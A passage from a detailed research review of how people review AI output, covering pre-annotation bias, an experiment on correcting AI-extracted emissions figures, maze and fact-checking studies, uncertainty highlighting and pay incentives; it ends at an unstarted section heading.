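In data labelling, a machine often provides the first answer, called a pre-annotation, to speed up the work. Beck and colleagues cite Mikulová and colleagues (2023) for the finding that pre-annotation reduces time and costs. They also cite Fort and Sagot (2010), who found that errors made with pre-annotation are more systematic and less random than those people make unaided.

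That difference matters because projects often have several people label each item and take the majority view. If five people answer a yes/no question and each is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five see the same suggestion, which is wrong 20% of the time, and always accept it, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time. The five labellers are then no more accurate than the suggestion alone.

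Agreement between the labellers would give the opposite impression. The five who copy the suggestion are unanimous on every item, while the five independent people are unanimous on only about a third. Beck and colleagues point out that studies reporting high quality from pre-annotation often measured it by agreement, which may overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion. Finding the errors requires answers from people who haven't seen the suggestion, or a known right answer.

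Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included such a group of unaided people. They recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Five people labelled each quotation. The aided groups saw labels suggested by a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Depending on the group, the suggestions appeared as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI", or as highlighted options in the form itself.

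The suggestions did not make people faster. On the New York quotations, people took 54 seconds per item unaided, 78 seconds with GPT-4's tags in the text, and 66 seconds with the options highlighted. The assisted groups may have spent some of the extra time on a question that only they answered, about how helpful the suggestions were. Their average rating was 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the New York experiments, they also reported more confidence in their answers than the unaided group.

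People adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels as the standard for scoring the language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly, because people had moved their labels toward the models' answers. A company that tests its model against labels made with the model's help will therefore get an inflated score.

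The experiment shows that suggestions changed the labels people chose, but not whether the labels got worse. These labels are matters of judgement, and even people without suggestions agreed with each other only at a low to medium level. Not every change should be counted as an uncorrected error, because some suggestions may have pointed people to a theme they had missed. People with suggestions also did not fail basic tests of understanding significantly more often.

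It does show that suggestions can influence people even when correcting them takes no extra effort. Where the tags appeared only as text, people still had to read them and fill in their own answers, so disagreeing with the model opened no extra box and required no justification. Anchoring could explain why they still followed the model, as could a reasonable belief that it was good at the task.

### How far this applies to AI review

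The survey evidence applies best to forms in which flagging an error creates work and accepting it does not. Reviewers often handle long runs of similar items, so they can learn which button is quicker. A form could copy the grouped format by letting reviewers flag all the errors first and enter the correct values afterwards. Judging by the surveys, they might then flag more errors, but they would omit some corrections or make them carelessly.

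The size of the effect is much harder to carry over from surveys to AI review. A survey respondent usually knows the answer, while a reviewer who suspects an error may be only half sure of it. Under the threshold rule, a modest amount of extra work is then enough to make the reviewer leave the error uncorrected. The reviewer also has a plausible answer on the screen, which a filter question doesn't provide. Both differences would make undercorrection worse than underreporting. On the other hand, a nurse or an accountant can get into serious trouble for approving a wrong figure, whereas a survey respondent faces no such consequences for forgetting to mention a purchase.

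This older research contains much less evidence about attitudes. Lyberg and colleagues wrote about verifiers who judge other people's work, and liking a colleague is different from having a general opinion of AI. Schroeder and colleagues found that labelling the suggestions as coming from AI made no notable difference to how helpful people rated them. However, this result is an average, so the label could have raised enthusiasts' ratings and lowered sceptics' ratings by equal amounts.

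## The experiment on correcting AI-extracted emissions figures

In a study published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues applied the idea behind the survey experiments to reviewing AI output. They asked people to review figures attributed to an AI, made rejecting a figure more work for some of them, and measured many participants' attitudes toward AI.

The 2,784 reviewers were US residents who did short paid tasks through the website Prolific. Each read three screens of instructions, saw two worked examples and then judged ten emissions figures like the 533 described earlier, each from a different company table.

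Beck and colleagues wrote these figures by hand rather than using an AI's output, which let them choose the type and exact location of each error. They imitated errors that a language model had made in an earlier project with the same sort of tables. Experts had worked out the right values for that project, so the researchers could score every answer.

Everyone saw the same ten tables. Three of them always came first, and only the other seven counted toward the results. Of those seven figures, four were wrong and three were right. The researchers varied three features of the task at random, which made eight groups:

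- Half of the reviewers had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- Half of them saw three right figures first, and the others saw three wrong ones.
- Half of them could win a bonus of £0.75, which went to the most accurate 10%.

In a separate survey a week before the task, 3,187 people answered six questions about their attitudes toward AI and automation on a seven-point scale. The researchers left this gap so that the survey would not influence the task. The median reviewer had completed 523 small jobs on Prolific, so few would have connected the two. All 3,187 were invited to the task, but only 1,230 completed it. Another 1,554 reviewers joined without taking the survey, so their attitudes are unknown.

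Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), contains an earlier version of the study with the same participants and a full table of regression results. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, predicting that having to enter the right value would reduce the number of flags and that the bonus would raise accuracy. They also predicted that attitudes and the first three figures would have an effect, but did not specify its direction.

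### Which errors reviewers found

Reviewers caught 82% of the errors where a figure was written incorrectly, for example with two digits confused. They caught about 77% of the errors where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the rules to see.

Reviewers had even more trouble with one correct figure, which only 21% of them accepted. It came from a BlackBerry table and gave the company's emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2). Companies can calculate these from the average emissions of the local grid (the location-based method) or from the particular electricity they have contracted to buy (the market-based method). Reviewers did worse than chance on both this figure and the error that depended on the rules.

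These two tables probably had a large influence on the overall results. Suppose the four scored errors were one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule. The shares of reviewers who accepted them would then be 18%, 23%, 23% and 69% respectively, an average undercorrection rate of 33%. About half of the accepted errors would be on the broken-rule table. Overall accuracy was about 67%, so the average overcorrection rate on the three correct figures would also be about 33%. The BlackBerry figure, which 79% of reviewers wrongly rejected, would account for four-fifths of that overcorrection.

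Neither the effort of correcting nor a favourable attitude toward the system is needed to explain such mistakes. Even a diligent reviewer who is sceptical of the AI will reject the BlackBerry figure if they have never heard of market-based emissions. Beck concludes that errors of this kind need expert reviewers. Beck also worries about the consequences for climate data, because companies that report their emissions unclearly may benefit if reviewers miss errors mainly in confusing tables.

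It's also unclear how many of the accepted errors were due to the AI's suggestion. No group extracted the figures unaided, which Beck acknowledges as a limitation. People working alone might have broken the same rule and written down the same wrong number. Under the strict definition of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues use, an expert must first give a right answer and then abandon it for the AI's wrong one, so none of these errors can be counted. The experiment also had no group that saw the same figures attributed to a person, so it cannot show whether the words "according to the AI" made a difference.

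### When flagging an error meant entering the right value

Reviewers who had to enter the right value flagged significantly fewer figures than those who did not. They accepted more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the right ones. The threshold rule predicts this pattern when correcting takes more effort.

Even so, their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Here is an example of how accuracy can rise while more errors get through. The error rates are invented to give about the same accuracy as in the experiment. Each group has 100 reviewers, who together judge 400 wrong figures and 300 right ones.

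| Invented example | Only flag | Flag and enter the right value |
|---|---|---|
| Undercorrection rate | 30% | 34% |
| Overcorrection rate | 40% | 30% |
| Wrong figures accepted | 120 | 136 |
| Right figures rejected | 120 | 90 |
| Figures judged properly | 460 | 474 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% |

In this example, the extra step lets 16 more errors through but prevents 30 correct figures from being rejected. Accuracy therefore goes up, but the results are worse if letting an error through does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a correct figure.

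If only one figure in ten were wrong, the same invented rates would give an accuracy of 61% without the extra step and 70% with it.

Rejecting a correct figure can also do more harm when reviewers have to replace it than when they only flag it. The replacement probably puts a wrong number into the data, whereas somebody else may check a flagged figure and find that it was right.

Beck's regression results, averaged over the other conditions and converted to percentages, suggest that requiring reviewers to enter the right value raised undercorrection by about 5 percentage points and lowered overcorrection by about 7. That is roughly 0.2 fewer correct flags and 0.2 fewer false flags per reviewer over the seven tables. The effect is small, and Beck and colleagues call it a weak tendency.

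In the regression, the two groups had about the same accuracy, possibly because it compares reviewers who took similar amounts of time. Beck mentions that reviewers took longer when they had to enter corrections, and those in the fastest quarter were less accurate than the rest. If the extra step improved accuracy partly by slowing people down, holding time constant would hide that part of the improvement. The raw comparison doesn't have this problem, since the requirement to enter a value was assigned at random. But the difference is only two percentage points (p = 0.028), so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

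### Avoiding work or looking again

The obvious explanation for the drop in flags is that people avoided the extra work, but having to enter the right value might also make reviewers look again. Someone who thinks 533 is wrong has to search the table for a better number. If the search leads back to 533, the reviewer withdraws the flag, and the extra work has prevented a mistake.

A second look would explain why reviewers rejected fewer correct figures, but it does not easily explain why they accepted more wrong ones, because rechecking a wrong figure should often confirm the error. Reviewers therefore probably accepted some figures to avoid the work of correcting them.

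Reviewers may also be willing to type a correction but unable to work out the right value. They may rightly sense that a figure breaks one of the rules, yet mark it as correct because the form requires a number. Reviewers who only have to flag the figure can act on the same suspicion without knowing the answer. If this explains the undercorrection, having to enter a value would increase it most for the errors that people find hardest to repair, whereas a dislike of typing should affect all kinds of error more evenly.

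Typing a number, searching for it and reconsidering a flag all take time, so the extra time doesn't show which of these caused it. A record of reviewers' clicks would help, because those who looked again or gave up would often have chosen "incorrect" first and then changed their answer. Another experiment could have some reviewers type a fixed phrase after each flag, which would add work without requiring them to find the right value.

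The experiment gives good evidence that requiring people to enter the right value changes what they flag, but weaker evidence that laziness is the reason. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, which would spare the judges both the extra work and the need to know the right value.

The effect might be bigger in a real job. The ten tables took about nine minutes in total, and Beck notes that entering values may become more of a burden as a task goes on, as seems to happen with follow-up questions in surveys. The experiment can't show whether the burden grew, because the software did not record the order in which each reviewer saw the tables.

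### The bonus and the first three figures

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to either error rate. Beck and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may already have been doing their best, that the bonus may have been too small, or that people may not have expected to win it.

The bonus was small. A reviewer with an average chance of winning could expect one-tenth of £0.75, or 7.5 pence, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95, an increase of about 4%. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a substantial reward would make people correct more errors.

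The threshold rule also implies that a bonus for accuracy should have reduced the effect of having to enter the right value, because the bonus raises both the gain from catching an error and the loss from rejecting a right figure. In the earlier example, the gain was 10 and the loss was 5, and the threshold for flagging was 0.33 without having to enter the right value and 0.53 with it. Doubling the gain and the loss leaves the first threshold at 0.33 but lowers the second to 13/30, or 0.43.

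The opposite happened in Beck, where reviewers who had both the bonus and the extra work flagged even fewer figures than the separate effects would predict. This does not fit well with the idea that people were weighing effort against reward. However, only two of the 16 such combined effects in the table are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the result could easily be due to chance.

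Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no meaningful difference to how reviewers treated the next seven. Leaving out people who gave the same answer to all ten tables did not change this.

This is surprising if people base how carefully they check an AI on their experience of it. Most reviewers probably noticed at least one of the first three errors, since reviewers caught about two-thirds of the later ones. But some may have missed all three, and because the researchers describe no feedback between the tables, those reviewers would have had no reason to think less of the AI.

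Reviewers may also have had firm expectations already. Suppose a reviewer's opinion of AI carries as much weight as having seen 50 outputs, 5 of them wrong. Three more wrong outputs would raise the expected error rate only from 10% to 15%. Beck and colleagues mention this possibility, and also the possibility that reviewers judged each figure on its own. If they did, it is hard to see why attitudes formed before the task would matter, unless those attitudes affect people in some way other than by changing how many errors they expect.

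### Time spent on the tables

Reviewers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and about as long when they judged a figure correctly as when they did not (55 seconds in both cases). Wrong figures would probably have taken longer if reviewers usually investigated further when they found something odd.

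Across all reviewers, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. However, the regression divided reviewers into four equal groups by speed, and the fastest quarter accepted clearly more errors than the other three, by about 13 percentage points. Among those three, extra time made little difference. A simple correlation can miss this sort of pattern, especially if some people leave the page open while doing something else.

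Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had any effect, which Beck takes as a sign that reviewers were already making a considerable effort. Some had written to the researchers to say the task interested them. Accuracy also varied a lot from table to table, which would not happen if most people were clicking through without reading. This is a fair argument about the typical reviewer, but the results for the fastest quarter suggest that many people could have found more errors by slowing down.

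This is only suggestive, because the experiment didn't assign reviewers to work quickly or slowly. Quick and slow reviewers may also differ in other ways, such as how well they read tables. Slower reviewers also rejected more correct figures, so some may have taken longer because they were confused.

### Reviewers who thought well of AI

Beck and colleagues divided the surveyed reviewers into four equal groups by their attitudes toward AI. The two groups with less favourable attitudes flagged more figures than the other two, accepted fewer wrong ones, rejected more right ones, and were more accurate overall.

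Beck compares the more favourable half of participants with the less favourable half, adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. The more favourable half had an undercorrection rate about 7 percentage points higher, an overcorrection rate about 3 points lower, and accuracy about 3 points lower.

Having to enter the right value reduced false flags by about 7 points and good flags by about 5. Among people with a favourable attitude toward the system, good flags were 7 points lower and false flags only 3 points lower. These people therefore seem to have been a little worse at telling right figures from wrong ones, as well as less ready to flag.

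Under the theories set out earlier, that suggests less careful checking rather than mere reluctance to contradict the AI. But the difference remains among reviewers with similar total times, so rushing alone can't explain it. Enthusiasts may have used the same time less well, perhaps by finding the number in the table without reading the rules. The measure of false flags is also rather poor, since it depends on three tables and probably mostly on BlackBerry, where reviewers who rejected the figure did so out of ignorance.

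The sceptics were more accurate partly because the experiment contained many errors. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave an advantage to people who expected errors. Given the differences above, sceptics are more accurate overall only if more than about a quarter of the figures are wrong.

A larger problem is that the researchers measured attitudes but could not assign them. People who dislike AI may differ from people who like it in education, experience with financial tables or general suspicion of what they read, and the regression included none of these. Also, someone who tends to agree with whatever is on the screen may agree with favourable statements about AI one week and with the AI's figures the next. That would link attitude to undercorrection even if people's opinions of AI had no effect on how they reviewed the figures.

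Reviewers completed the survey a week before the task, so the questions about AI are less likely to have put them on their guard or made them try to act consistently with their answers. Their performance on the task also cannot have changed the attitudes they reported.

Another reason for caution is that the 1,554 reviewers who had not taken the survey were as inaccurate as the enthusiasts. The two groups' regression coefficients for accuracy in Beck are almost identical, at −0.120 and −0.121. If the unsurveyed reviewers' attitudes were as varied as those of the surveyed reviewers, and attitude were the main difference between people, their accuracy should have been about halfway between that of the sceptics and that of the enthusiasts.

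The reviewers who hadn't taken the survey may have liked AI more. But the surveyed reviewers may have been unusually conscientious, since they had responded to a second invitation a week after the first, and 61% of those invited did not. Beck and colleagues treat the unsurveyed reviewers as typical of an ordinary labelling project. If so, the results for the sceptics who returned for the second task may apply better to careful sceptics than to sceptics in general.

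The researchers suggest that AI developers, who probably think well of AI, may miss errors when they check their own systems. That could be true, but the experiment offers little support for it. Developers also know a lot about how such systems fail, which might matter more than a general liking for them.

### Is attitude the strongest predictor?

Beck and colleagues state in the published version that attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictor of performance, "surpassing demographic factors in importance". The summary of the study in Beck claims only that characteristics beyond the standard demographic ones significantly affect how people review. The regression results there do not support the stronger claim.

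The table below gives some of the coefficients. A positive coefficient means a higher rate than in the comparison group. Most of these rates are near one-third or two-thirds, where a coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to about 2 percentage points.

| Reviewers compared | Accuracy | Undercorrection |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable to AI, against less favourable | −0.12 | +0.32 |
| Aged 35–54, against 18–34 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
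| Aged 55 and over, against 18–34 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Men, against women | +0.06 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Black, against Asian | −0.35 | +0.74 |
| White, against Asian | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.25 |
| Second-fastest quarter, against fastest | +0.27 | −0.55 |

Attitude has larger coefficients than age or sex, but the difference between Black and Asian reviewers is more than twice the difference between the two attitude groups, for both accuracy and undercorrection. The difference between Black and White reviewers is also larger than the one for attitude, so the pattern doesn't depend on choosing Asian reviewers as the comparison group. The difference between the fastest reviewers and the next fastest is larger than the one for attitude too.

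The analysis in Beck might understate the effect of attitude, because splitting people into two halves groups strong opinions with mild ones. Beck and colleagues later used quarters. If attitudes follow a bell curve and their effect is constant across the scale, the gap between the top and bottom quarters should be about 1.6 times the gap between the two halves. That would give coefficients of about −0.19 for accuracy and +0.52 for undercorrection, which are still smaller than the differences between Black and Asian reviewers.

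A large difference that concerns a small group may explain less of the overall variation than a moderate difference between two halves of the sample, so the size of a coefficient isn't the only way to judge a predictor. One could defend the published claim on this basis, but would need to calculate how much each characteristic improves the predictions and deal with the missing attitude scores of more than half the reviewers.

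These results don't show that ethnicity explains why people miss errors. The regression does not include education, income, or working conditions, such as using a phone in a noisy room, which would make the tables harder to read. Such differences could explain the ethnic gap, and other unmeasured differences could explain the attitude gap. The reasonable conclusion is that attitude predicted undercorrection about as well as some ordinary background characteristics and better than others.

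Beck and colleagues also summarise their study by saying that who does the reviewing "matters more than how the AI performs". The experiment can't support such a broad comparison, because everyone reviewed the same seven scored figures, with the same four errors, so the AI's performance on them never varied. Only the first three figures differed, to test whether first impressions last.

Within the seven tables, the kind of error mattered much more than the reviewer's attitude. Reviewers caught 82% of the misspelt figures and 31% of those that broke the rules, a difference of 51 percentage points. The difference between enthusiasts and sceptics was about 7 points.

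## Experiments that change the effort of checking

Beck and colleagues varied the work that followed a flag but gave everyone the same tables to check. Other researchers have varied how hard it is to find out whether an AI's answer is right, in experiments where rejecting the answer takes little or no extra work.

### Five studies with mazes

Much of this work goes back to Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with suggestions from an AI. Each maze had a starting point and four exits, only one of which connected to the start. Participants saw the exit the AI suggested and chose one themselves. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could make it wrong on one maze in five, about as often as people were wrong in pilot tests. Participants learned whether each answer was right during practice but got no feedback afterwards.

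The mazes were easy (a 10 by 10 grid), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so these participants could catch the error by following the route, without solving the maze.

The table gives the main results. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, the usual scale for yes/no outcomes, so the last column shows what each one would mean for someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions.

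| Change | Estimated reduction in accepting wrong suggestions (95% interval) | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze instead of medium, no route shown | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 2% |
| Drawn route instead of none, easy maze | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| Drawn route instead of none, medium maze | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| Drawn route instead of none, hard maze | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
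| Drawn route instead of written, medium maze | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
| Drawn route instead of written, hard maze | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

The drawn route clearly helped in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that it made no difference in the easy mazes, as their theory predicts, but the interval is too wide to rule out an effect. The estimate for the medium mazes is about as large as the estimate for the bonus, but less certain.

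The written route was a list of steps ("left, up, right") that participants had to trace for themselves. People who saw it accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no route at all. So an explanation that was hard to use didn't help people catch errors, but it also didn't make them trust the AI more when it was wrong.

In a further test, the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, which made the error very obvious. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. They probably saw about three wrong suggestions each, or about 45 in total, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several per cent.

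Comparing easy mazes with harder ones isolates the effort of checking less well than comparing explanations does. The researchers excluded any medium or hard maze that all six of their test solvers got right, so some participants must have tried to solve a maze and failed. A participant who mistakenly picks a wrong exit will pick the same one as the AI about one time in three, and the study counts that as overreliance. Some of the extra undercorrection in harder mazes therefore comes from failed attempts to solve them. The comparison between drawn and written routes avoids this problem because the mazes were equally difficult and the routes had the same content.

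Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried to show the same thing with questions about Wikipedia text, using one paragraph for the easy version and five for the hard one. The effect didn't look large, so they stopped both studies early and did not report the values. They suggest that five paragraphs were hardly more work than one, since many participants described skimming or searching for key words. They may well be right, but checking an answer against a few paragraphs is much closer to ordinary review work than solving a maze, and it is a little worrying that the results supported the theory only after the researchers switched to mazes.

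### Putting a price on easier checking

The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up to make checking easier. It used cognitive effort discounting, which finds the point at which a person is indifferent between a harder task for more money and an easier one for less.

Participants could earn 100 credits working with the AI's suggestion alone, or 50 working with the suggestion and an explanation. If they chose the explanation, the reward for that option fell to 25 for the next maze, and if they refused it, the reward rose to 75. After five such choices, the reward should be close to the amount at which the participant has no preference between the two options. Someone who ends up at 40 credits has given up 60 for the explanation, and the researchers take that as its value to that person.

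The 76 participants valued the drawn route at 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they valued it at 19 credits more than the written route. At the study's exchange rate, 19 credits was worth about 2 cents, the base pay for six seconds of work.

The exact amounts may be unreliable because the paper's formula and text disagree. The formula would raise the reward from 25 to 37.5 credits after a participant chose the explanation twice in a row, but the text describes a reward that keeps falling. The method also shows only that people like having the explanation. They might give up credits for it because it helps them catch errors, or because it makes them feel better about accepting the suggestion.

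### Showing reviewers the evidence

Language models can produce an explanation for almost any answer, but few of these explanations are as easy to check as a line through a maze. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, because they don't help the person verify the answer.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* with a task much like the emissions one. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

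| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Undercorrection rate (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Overcorrection rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from accuracy and acceptance, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article.

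The explanation made judging faster without making checking easier. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had some reason to treat the explanation as an independent check. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Without these explanations, undercorrection might have been even higher.

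The three paragraphs look like the better tool, but they had limits. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species, accuracy was somewhat lower than with the full text, but not significantly. Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting material, so their results show how well people check once they open it but can't show whether shorter material leads more people to do so.

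Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured how often people open the evidence when judging an AI's verdicts. Their 208 participants judged verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents for each claim one click away on the same screen. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By comparison, Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

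The studies differed in their tasks and participants as well as in how easily people could reach the evidence. Easier access would fit the theory, but it cannot be confidently credited with the difference in results. Everyone in this study had the same easy access, and the researchers varied the explanations instead. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that read an explanation. The explanations replaced some of the checking, yet the share of wrong verdicts that people used, 36% overall, did not differ significantly between the groups.

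Links may also help people who never click on them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on correct ones. Warren and colleagues describe a question-answering experiment where listing sources was associated with less overreliance, even though people clicked a source only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that the sources' credibility may have mattered more than their contents, in which case making checking easier is not the only way links work.

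### Evidence without a verdict

In the largest of these experiments, from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) asked people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. A second AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people, and focused on 280 sentences on which the second AI had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

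People working without help were right 67% of the time. Those who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73% of the time, the only significant improvement from any form of help. The quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64% compared with 62%).

The fuller output, which showed the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, helped more when the verdict was correct, with people reaching 86% accuracy. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw this output did significantly worse than unaided people.

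Every form of help made people slower. The quotations may still have made checking easier, because people may check more when each check is more productive. Time per item is therefore a poor measure of how hard checking is. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the fastest group missed the most errors.

The benefit of the quotations also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of people again, the accuracy of those working alone on the difficult sentences had risen from 67% to 74%, and the quotations no longer improved it significantly. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70%. Easier access to evidence may most help people who don't yet know how to find it.

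### Highlighting what the AI is unsure about

A reviewer who can't check everything might save effort by checking only the doubtful parts. Several systems therefore colour words or sentences according to the model's uncertainty.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

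The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with no sign that the increase was limited to the AI's correct answers. The scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

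These results are a problem for a simple version of the effort theory, in which pointing people toward likely errors should help them catch more. Highlighting has to mark the right places to help, but Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adds that word-by-word highlighting reflects uncertainty about word choice, not meaning. If a model gives "large" and "big" similar probabilities, the highlighting may mark that word in red and leave a wrong dose unmarked.

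*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty within an answer, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked any text that isn't highlighted as uncertain. The method finds the least uncertainty where a model repeats the same false claim every time it answers, so a reviewer who checks only the highlights would miss those errors.

Time pressure should have the opposite effect to easier checking, but the studies covered here offer little evidence on it. Warren and colleagues gave everyone five minutes per claim, so they could not compare different time limits. Marcoccia and colleagues report that in Shaw and Nave's experiments, time pressure did not eliminate people's tendency to follow a mistaken AI.

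### Noticing an error and correcting it

In nearly all these experiments, people who noticed an error could reject it with a click. Warren and colleagues asked a short extra question of anyone who declined to use the AI's verdict, but they did so in every group, so we can't isolate the question's effect. We can learn from these results about how people notice errors, but very little about whether they correct the ones they notice.

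The mazes are a partial exception. A participant who saw the route cross a wall knew that the suggestion was wrong but not which exit was right, and finding it in a hard maze could take a lot of work. Even so, nobody in the group with the blue warning accepted a wrong suggestion. But participants could avoid that work by picking another exit at random, which the measure of overreliance would still count as rejecting the AI, so the result doesn't show that people are willing to do the work of correcting once they are sure of an error. They couldn't avoid the work this way on a form that requires a correct value and a written reason.

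Without an explanation, the maze task also combines the effort of checking with the effort of correcting. People have to solve the maze both to check the suggested exit and to find the right one, so a harder maze increases both kinds of effort.

Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong outputs, notice 40 and flag 30. Making correction effortless would directly add at most 10 flags. If better evidence let them notice 80 errors and they still flagged three-quarters of them, they would flag 30 more. Easier correction might also encourage some people to look harder. To measure this, a study would have to change the effort of correcting and keep the effort of checking the same.

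Very few experiments change the effort of checking. Of the experiments on reviewing AI output described so far, only the one by Beck and colleagues varied the work required after an error was flagged. Even in that experiment, people who had to enter the correct value also had to find it, so the effects of the two tasks can't be separated.

### When paying people helps

If people skip checks to save effort, paying them more for being right should reduce undercorrection. It did in the maze experiments, but the bonus in the emissions task made no meaningful difference. These experiments and two others offered quite different rewards.

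| Task | Reward | Who could earn it | Could effort reveal the error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | 50 cents per correct maze, compared with 1 cent | Everyone, on every maze | Yes, everything needed was on the screen | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted |
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | £0.75 once | The most accurate 10% | For some errors, but others required knowledge of the rules | No meaningful difference |
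| Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | One hour's pay | Anyone at least 80% accurate | Sometimes, by searching the web | No reduction in overreliance |
| Film details (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Everyone, on every question | Mainly by remembering the film | Fewer requests for advice, slightly more right answers |

The size of the reward can't explain all of this. In the maze study, 114 people did half their mazes at each rate. With about eight mazes at 50 cents each, they could earn some $4, roughly their base pay. The fact-checkers could also double their pay. The emissions bonus was tiny by comparison.

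The conditions for earning the reward probably mattered too. People were sure to earn 50 cents for solving one more maze. An extra minute on one sentence could help a fact-checker earn the bonus only if it raised their accuracy above 80%, and unaided people without a bonus got 67% of the difficult sentences right. Many fact-checkers may have thought the bonus was out of reach, and others may have expected to get it without the extra effort.

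Fact-checkers who were offered the bonus spent longer on each sentence. Among those working unaided, accuracy on the sentences that the AI had misjudged rose from 61% to 67%, a barely statistically significant difference. But those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still misled when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that this differs from the maze result.

Effort helps only if a check can find the error. The earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile assumed that a check always settles the matter. If a check reveals an existing error only with probability q, the rule becomes

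p > k / [q(B − c)],

where p is the chance of an error, k the effort of checking, B the gain from catching an error and c the effort of correcting it. Take B = 10, k = 1 and c = 0. For misspelt emissions figures, of which reviewers caught 82%, checking would be worthwhile whenever p was above 0.12. For the error that depended on the rules, of which they caught 31%, p would have to be above 0.32. Doubling the reward would lower that to 0.16, but reviewers who checked would still miss about 69 in 100 of these errors.

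Everyone in the maze study worked at both pay rates, and no group worked without a bonus. Some people may have made less effort than usual for 1 cent after seeing that the same work could earn 50. The study shows that pay can change how often people accept a wrong suggestion, but a raise from normal pay might have a smaller effect.

In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, where the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, money raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment and from 11% to 16% in another. When the advice appeared unprompted, money raised the share from 7% to 14%. People without access to the AI got about 30% right in the first two experiments, so money recovered only part of the accuracy lost by having the advice.

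Employers could also pay people for the effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses for people who solved tasks themselves instead of taking the AI's recommendation. Average reliance on the AI fell from 0.51 to 0.13 with a bonus that was always available, and to 0.20 with a more selective one. But people who could always get the bonus said they did the task themselves even when they agreed with the AI, just to collect the money, and the extra effort did not improve the results.

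## Studies of reviewers' attitudes, measured and manipulated

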